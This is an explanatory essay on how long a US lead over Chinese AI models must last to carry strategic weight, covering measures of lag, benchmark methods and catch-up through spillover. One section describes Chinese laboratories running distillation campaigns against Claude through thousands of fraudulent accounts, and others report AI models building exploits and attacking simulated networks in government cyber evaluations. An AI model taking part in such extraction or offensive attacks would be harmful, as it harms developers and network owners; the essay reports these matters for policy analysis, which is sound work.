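# How long a lead in AI must be to matter strategically

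## What a lead in AI is and when it matters

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage that one country or company holds over others in building or using AI systems. Most discussion concerns the United States and China and focuses on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Officials tend to state the lead in time. Jake Sullivan, National Security Adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

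Opinions differ widely on what a lead in AI is worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI systems rapidly take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes a lead of 12 to 24 months as "enormously advantageous". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that technologies of this kind change national power through wide use over decades. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line.

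Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people mean different things by "lead" and have different ideas of what a lead would gain.

### Ahead in what?

A country can lead in the quality of its best AI model, in compute, or in use. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. A country leads in use when more of its firms, agencies and military units use AI for real work, or when they get more out of it.

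In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who wrote a book comparing the two countries, says that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead on models and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. A sevenfold advantage in compute does not correspond to any fixed number of months, because a country can spend compute on training a better model or on serving more users. A lead in the use of AI has no customary unit, so Ding uses figures for a related technology, cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate.

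The three leads reinforce one another, but different countries can hold them. Anthropic ranks model quality as the most important front but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting near-frontier AI to work faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Ding doubts that China would adopt AI faster, citing the cloud figures. Neither thinks that having the best model is enough on its own.

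The word "diffusion" has two meanings in this literature. Arbel and Tokson use it for knowledge leaking from one developer to another, while Ding uses it for the spread of a technology through an economy or an armed force. Here, "spillover" means the first and "diffusion" only the second. Spillover, whether by publication, copying or theft, shrinks the leader's advantage in models, and a country needs diffusion to benefit from the models it has.

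### Gap, lag, catch-up and conversion

Suppose the leader's models improve by 2 points a month on a test of AI ability. They scored 100 in January and score 116 in September, when the follower releases its first model to score 100.

The **capability gap** is the difference in ability at one moment, here 16 points. The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, here 8 months, and this is what people usually mean by "months behind". According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter them) have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-5.5. This example compares open models with closed ones, not China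 with America, but it shows why both measures are useful. The lag is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much models improved in that time, and the same lag means a wider gap when progress is faster.

The measured lag also depends on how an analyst dates the leader's arrival at the follower's score. yaroslavvb's blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the date on which a proprietary model first reached the same score, and so puts the open model GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Exact matches are rare, however, because scores jump from one release to the next. Suppose the leader in the example released a model scoring 96 in November and one scoring 104 in March, but none scoring 100. The follower's lag is 10 months measured from the November model, 6 months from the March model, and 8 months from the point where a straight line between them reaches 100. scaling01's newsletter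 article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* sets out these three options and prefers the fitted line. Two analysts who agree on every score and release date can therefore report lags of 6 and 10 months for the same pair of laboratories.

**Catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. The follower in the example is 16 points behind. At the leader's pace of 2 points a month, it would need 8 months, the same as the calendar lag. It would need only 4 months if it could gain 4 points a month by copying what the leader has already worked out, but 16 months if a shortage of chips held it to 1 point a month. Knowing that the follower is eight months behind isn't enough to tell which of these applies, because the lag measures only past progress.

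**Conversion time** is the time from having a capable model to having a usable effect, such as a fielded weapon or higher output. If the leader's January model were the first that could reliably plan an army's supplies, the army would still have to test it, connect it to its records, secure it and retrain its staff. If all this took a year, the army's logistics would improve only the following January. The political scientist James Fearon describes a harder case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An AI system might have brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, but those ideas would still need factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed force that received the drones would face thousands more decisions before it could fight with them. Conversion time depends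 on the organisation and the task at least as much as on the model. Estimates for military uses run from Anthropic's "weeks, not years" to the decades that Ding found for electricity.

### How long the leader has a capability to itself

Lag and conversion time together fix the **exclusive period**, the time in which the leader can use a capability and the rival cannot. The calculation is plain arithmetic rather than a finding from the literature. Count from the month in which the leader first has a good enough model. The leader can use the capability once its own conversion time has passed. The rival must wait out the calendar lag to get an equal model, and then its own conversion time as well. Subtracting one date from the other gives:

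exclusive period = calendar lag + rival's conversion time − leader's conversion time

Three cases, all with a lag of 8 months, show how much turns on the last two terms.

| Case | Leader's conversion time | Rival's conversion time | Leader can use it from | Rival can use it from | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both convert quickly | 1 month | 1 month | month 1 | month 9 | 8 months |
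| Both convert slowly | 36 months | 36 months | month 36 | month 44 | 8 months |
| Rival converts faster | 36 months | 24 months | month 36 | month 32 | none; the rival is first by 4 months |

When both sides convert in a month, the leader's advantage depends almost entirely on the lag in models. Even if the rival could convert instantly, the leader would be the only one with the capability for 7 months. If both sides take three years to convert, the leader still gets its 8 months, but much later, and the lag or the two armed forces can change a good deal in the meantime. In the last case, the country with the worse model fields the capability first. It doesn't have to be far better at conversion, because if the leader takes 36 months, a rival that takes 28 has already cancelled the lag.

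So a lead of a few months at the frontier matters most where conversion is quick. Skill at using AI matters most where conversion is slow, and there the usual dispute over whether the lag is six months or nine is irrelevant, since a one-year error in estimating either side's conversion time would outweigh the three-month difference.

The first term in the formula is the time the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Published estimates instead measure how long ago the leader passed the rival's present level. The two are equal only while the lag holds steady. If the rival steals the leader's model, for example, the first term falls to almost zero almost immediately.

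Even when the result is positive, a lead matters only if the period is long enough to achieve something and the rival cannot counter the lead without matching the model.

How long a lead must last depends on its holder's aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that even brief exclusive possession of an idea can be profitable, for instance by letting its owner trade on the knowledge that a technology has become feasible before markets find out. At the other extreme, a state that wants to dominate all its rivals must do so before any of them catches up.

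A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from the claim that at several points in the last 300 years, a great power could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He argues that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would give the same advantage as 30 years did then. The 8-month lead in the example would then equal 7 to 67 years. Kokotajlo presents this as an argument by analogy and is not very confident in it. Its weak point is the time it takes to turn research into military power. The analogy works if factories, shipyards and armies speed up along with research. Otherwise, a leader could have designs decades ahead of its rival's but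 have built nothing from them by the time the rival catches up.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counter to a lead in AI. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people can, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival that lacked it. His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose bomb keeps it quite secure against invasion. Such a state could answer AI-enabled threats without AGI, for example by disconnecting its nuclear command from outside networks or smuggling warheads past missile defences. The attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike, in which an enormous number of things must go right the first time.

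Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects in Situational Awareness that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would find hidden submarines and mobile launchers and sabotage them with tiny drones. Nobody can test either forecast, but Fearon's requires weaker assumptions, because the defender needs only some of its weapons to survive, while the attacker must be sure of disabling nearly all of them. However, his argument covers only invasion and extortion over vital interests. A lead could still matter in espionage, in trade, or in a crisis over a third territory.

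### What a lead can be good for

People who say that a lead in AI "matters" may mean anything from higher software profits for a year to world domination. The strongest meaning is a **decisive strategic advantage**. Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". How large an advantage this requires depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy.

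A decisive advantage also requires far more than being stronger. In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a vastly more powerful country failed to impose the political order it wanted. The United States had crushed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991, but its superiority in battle did not later give it control of Iraq. Mateusz therefore separates a decisive advantage from lesser ones that improve a country's position in negotiations, or that would let it win a major war but with heavy losses.

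A **temporary military or intelligence edge** is the next grade down. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together unaided. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first access and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Such an edge ends when the rival catches up or fixes the vulnerabilities, but the leader may keep what it took in the meantime, such as copied files or hidden access to a network.

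**Economic gain** requires less of a lead. Copying and applying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has what Bostrom calls a period of effective monopoly even where no law prevents imitation. The value of this period depends on whether customers stay once imitators arrive. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they do, because AI products show few of the network effects that keep people on a social network, and users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience. They acknowledge that there are strong arguments on both sides.

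A lead can also give a developer **room for caution**. Bostrom imagines that an advanced system, once otherwise complete, needs six more months of work to make it safe. In a tight race, a developer that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. If its closest rival lags by 8 months, it could do the work and still be 2 months ahead. The leader benefits here by using up its lead, and the calendar lag itself matters most because the safety work has to be done before the model is put to any use.

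The same lead can be long enough for one of these purposes and too short for another. Six months, for example, might earn a company a lot of money but give a state no way to coerce anyone.

### The missing finish line

Arbel and Tokson observe that the AI "race" has no winning point comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, because each side keeps accumulating capabilities and each advance soon reaches the other side. Military research can bring a temporary advantage on the battlefield, but weapons have always spread to other states with the means to build them. Arbel and Tokson argue that lasting victory would require permanently disabling the competitor, whether by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation until it submitted.

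Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead but rejects the word "race", calling the competition "an ongoing contest for advantage". Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use the technology. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence first, much as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. Roggeveen thinks getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, and would have mattered as much had Germany or Japan done so, but he finds it less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. In his view, whether AI development is a race depends on how powerful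 a weapon AI turns out to be and on whether the two countries are in a fight for survival or a long contest.

The objection rules out the idea that one side will gain a permanent advantage by reaching some threshold first, but a lead still has value. Arbel and Tokson themselves call American superiority beneficial "on the margin". A leader that stays 8 months ahead and converts quickly has each new capability to itself for 8 months, and this benefit continues for as long as the lead lasts.

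The AI race could have a finish line after all if AI systems came to do most of the work of building better AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect this to happen. In their view, the gap would then widen by itself, so whoever reached that point first, even by a little, could make the lead insurmountable and use it to shut down everyone else's programmes. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, would accelerate progress enough, given the limits of hardware and electricity. They also argue that if governments do intend to use a temporary lead to subdue a rival for ever, they are planning a war of domination and should tell the public so instead of calling it a race.

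## How large the gap between American and Chinese models is

Published estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to a year. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts it at "two to three months" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts it at 3 to 12 months in a report translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Other sources give the gap as a percentage and call the two countries nearly level.

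Most of this spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for turning scores into dates. On broad sets of tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 trailed the best American ones by roughly five to eight months. The gap was smaller on exam questions and larger on long, unfamiliar tasks.

### How the US standards agency arrives at eight months

The American government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about 8 months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

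CAISI used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring) in five domains. The table gives percentage scores for V4 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It averages the three mathematics tests into one score.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
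| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics | Average of three competition tests | 98 | 94 | 96 |

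A plain average of these scores would be hard to compare with results from earlier years, because older models took different tests. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an unknown capability θ*ᵢ*, every task *j* has an unknown difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

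probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit more capable succeeds 73 percent of the time, and one two units more capable succeeds 88 percent of the time. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. This puts two models on the same scale even if they took few of the same tests, much as an examiner can compare students from different years if some of the questions overlap. For its chart of progress over time, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave each of the five domains equal weight.

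In the last step, CAISI converts the capability gap into a time lag. It plots each model by capability and release date, fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. That distance is the lag in calendar time, about 8 months.

The gap in scores was also large. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

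### How far to trust the eight months

DeepSeek's own results give a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's reported tests and got the same score, so it probably did not set the model up badly.

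But CAISI's estimate also has weaknesses. Cyber and abstract reasoning each make up a fifth of the weight for V4, and each rests on a single benchmark. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Mathematics makes up another fifth, but every strong model gets nearly everything right, so the tests do little to distinguish them. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private to stop developers from training on it. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI.

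Epoch AI, which computes its capabilities index separately, gives V4 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0. GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before V4, so the two organisations agree about how far V4 is behind.

Another problem is that V4 may not have been China's best model. Four days before its release, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151 points in the same Epoch data. That score falls between those of American models from October and November 2025, which puts K2.6 five to six months behind. The margins of error on the two Chinese scores overlap, so K2.6 may not be better than V4. Still, testing only one company's model can overstate a country's lag by a couple of months.

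### Epoch's seven months, and what they hide

Epoch AI has also measured the lag for each day, as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

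The frontier sped up during this period, so an average lag of 7 months does not mean that the capability gap was stable. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The record on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A constant 7-month lag would have meant a gap of 3.5 points at the older pace and about 8 at the newer one.

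### Why eight points can be four months or seven

Nearly all of the leading Chinese models have been open, so Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models since January 2026 is relevant to the gap between American and Chinese models. Its two headline figures, 8 points and 4 months, look inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, 8 points should take 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

The difference comes mainly from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates every model's score each time. If the open model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5 percent of these redraws, Epoch counts it as caught up, even if its best estimate is lower than the closed model's. When Epoch requires the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

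Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in the version of the index that Epoch used for this comparison. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to about 153.5 on 18 November 2025, five months before K2.6 came out, so by best estimates K2.6 was five months behind. But K2.6's plausible range ran from 148 to 159. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of redraws, it would count as level with Gemini under Epoch's rule. Its lag would then be measured from the next record, which OpenAI set on 11 December, and would be a little over four months.

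The remaining one-month difference, between six and seven months, probably comes from the jumps in score between releases. Epoch counts from the last day the best closed model's score was no higher, the day before a better model came out. When a score falls between those of two releases, this gives the shorter of the two possible gaps. Dividing the difference in points by the yearly trend in effect uses a fitted line instead.

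Six or seven months is the better figure for judging strategic advantage. The four-month figure is based on counting a model as equal to one it probably trails. This rule becomes more lenient as the tests become less precise.

### How models can be 3 percent and five months apart

Several widely quoted figures suggest that American and Chinese models are nearly equal. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by China Daily, says the gap had "effectively closed" by March 2026, with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported in October that the gap had fallen again, to about 3 percent, after DeepSeek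 released V4.1 Flash.

A model can score only a few percent lower than another and still be months behind. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scores 157.3 points, 3 percent below the 162.5 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. But American models had passed K3's score between 5 February and 5 March, four to five months before K3 came out. The percentage is small because the models score around 160 and the frontier gains only 14 points a year, so a whole year of progress raises the score by only about 9 percent.

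The percentage isn't meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Item response theory uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so subtracting 100 from every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change its predictions. K3 would then score 57.3 and Fable 5 would score 62.5, a gap of 8 percent.

Stanford's figure comes from a preference leaderboard, where users see two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. The leaderboard turns these votes into chess-style ratings. If the top model has a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means users prefer its answer 56 percent of the time. This is useful to a company that sells a chatbot, but users mostly ask questions that several models can answer well, and they often can't tell whether a long proof or a piece of security software is correct.

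Another problem with ordinary percentage scores is that they bunch together near 100. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent and V4 95 percent across the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond. Across the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 averaged 76 percent and V4 41 percent. Someone could therefore use the same two models to show either parity or a wide American lead, depending on which tests they chose.

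### Kimi K3 and the rest of 2026

The lag seems to have shrunk in the middle of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and so about six months behind. In cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar change in cyber skills, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). Recent open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

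Kimi K3 followed on 16 July, and its lag depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Where K3 stood | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, a preference leaderboard | level with GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier | about zero |
| Artificial Analysis index, weighted towards agents and coding | third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's index | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
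| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months |

The Arena result comes from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and the others come from scaling01. The Epoch row also holds for the scores Epoch has published since. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, because agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it, and prefers Epoch's index for general ability. That preference seems right for comparing frontier models, but the first two rows may be a better guide to which model businesses will buy.

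The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with American models but doesn't estimate the gap in months. K3 had to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. K3 never managed this, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

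scaling01 also estimated the lag that determines an exclusive period, which is the time Chinese models would take to reach a level that an American model had already reached. The fitted Chinese trend reached the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Trends for the fastest-improving Chinese companies gave a little under 9. These forecasts assume that progress continues in straight lines, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself a conversion from Anthropic's own index. Even so, they show that a follower can match a five-month-old model today and still need twice as long to match the leader's newest one.

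Some reports from the autumn suggest that the gap is small, while others warn that it may grow. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited "near-frontier performance" as one reason why American businesses were adopting Chinese models. Later that month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nine months is a possible future lag, so it is consistent with the measurements from the summer. For the best Chinese models available in mid-2026, a lag of five to six months fits the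 broad indices best.

### What public tests miss

Developers can improve a model's score on a well-known test without improving it much at anything else. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public tests. Epoch therefore expects its own estimate of the gap to be too small.

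The choice of tests can make a model look better than it is, even if the model wasn't trained on them. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the tests covered vision or agentic tasks, and none covered cyber skills, biology or very long documents.

An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed the same pattern when CAISI (2025) tested it. It scored 93 percent on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking tasks where GPT-5 scored 73 percent. According to China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told an interviewer that Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools.

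Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from the earlier date adds six weeks to the American lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the lead should be adjusted by the difference between the two countries' delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the American delay. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than that, an apparent Chinese catch-up may partly reflect American caution about releasing them.

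Benchmark scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run, or how many copies a country can run at once. Two models with equal scores can need very different amounts of computing for each answer. scaling01 judges that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. That would matter in a conflict where each side wanted to run as many copies as possible.

### What a month is worth

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

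If both sides follow this trend and one is *L* months behind, the leader's models can do tasks 2^(*L* ÷ 3.6) times as long. For comparison, the table also uses a doubling time of 7 months, which METR found in 2025 for the preceding six years.

| Lag | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio, doubling every 7 months | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months |
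|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 1.8 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 6 | 2.4 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 11 | 16 minutes |

A follower six months behind thus has a model that can do about a day's work, while a follower nine months behind has one that can do a morning's. The ratio is very sensitive to the doubling time, especially for long lags. With the 4-month doubling time that scaling01 uses, a 24-month lag gives a ratio of 64 instead of 100. The rows for longer lags also assume that the trend holds for the whole period and that the follower stays that far behind in the kinds of work that METR tests.

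scaling01 argues from this trend that models far better than people at programming would be a "gigantic strategic advantage" for whoever controls them. That may prove true, but a tenfold ratio in task length isn't a tenfold ratio in power. A longer horizon gives the leader something new only if a valuable task lies between the two horizons. With horizons of 27 and 8.5 hours, both sides can automate a five-hour job, and neither can reliably automate one that takes a month. The follower can often split a long job into shorter pieces and have people check and join them, at some cost in time and labour. Nor does the measure cover conversion time, or work whose results are hard to check automatically.

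The horizon also depends on how reliably a model is required to succeed. In the joint test of K3, UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. If failure carries no penalty and attempts are independent, ten tries with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try by one of those American models. A follower with enough computing power could then make up for a weaker model by trying more often. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might get the attacker shut out.

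## How fast a follower catches up

A follower can catch up through its own research or through spillover from the leader. Spillover usually takes fewer resources, because the leader has already run the experiments that failed. But if the leader stops advancing, the follower has less and less left to copy. How long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own research, and informed people disagree about that.

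### Papers, people and open models

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, calls the free movement of AI's main algorithmic ideas across borders "idea fluidity." Researchers posted about 12,500 AI papers to the preprint server arXiv in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. American laboratories published some of the most important ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

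A follower can learn a lot even when the leader publishes little, because once others know that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute.

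Copying still takes time and money. Epoch AI notes that a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three more months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), two Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still pay to find out what works, even though they can copy.

Researchers carry knowledge when they change jobs, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, and they move both ways between the United States and China. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but China has become less dependent on people trained abroad. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China, according to an analysis that Dotterrer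 cites. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and doubts that most Chinese advances come from theft or copying. A count of papers doesn't measure the quality of the ideas in them, and Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with many of the most notable ones. But DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and for training reasoning models are real inventions, and other laboratories now use them.

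Open-weight models spread knowledge in both directions too. Other Chinese laboratories built on R1 within months of its release. American companies also use Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, after the main training run. The coding company Cursor built a product on the same Chinese model. Since most of the best open models are now Chinese, the leader can easily study the follower's work.

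### What distillation is worth

Distillation mainly helps the follower, and it is the best-documented way of catching up. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, payment patterns and other technical traces. According to Anthropic, one of the three, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects the figures.

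| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they totaled only about 1.2 billion tokens. MiniMax thus had ample data for a serious effort, but DeepSeek probably did not get enough from Claude alone.

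These counts don't show how much better the Chinese models became. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can substitute for several times more compute, but probably not for ten times more, which is about the compute advantage of the richest laboratories. One piece of evidence comes from smaller models distilled from R1. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, but 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34 percent on the science questions. Distillation therefore saves a lot of compute for a narrow skill, but less for broad ability.

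Distillation also helps mainly at one stage of training. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that developers use a stronger model's answers, typically to about a million prompts, to give a new model its first habits of reasoning. The new model then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on this second stage.

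The American government takes a much stronger view. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. The agencies give long lists of models the companies distilled, but do not estimate how much distillation helped. At least one list contains an error. It includes GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

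### Kimi K3 as a test case

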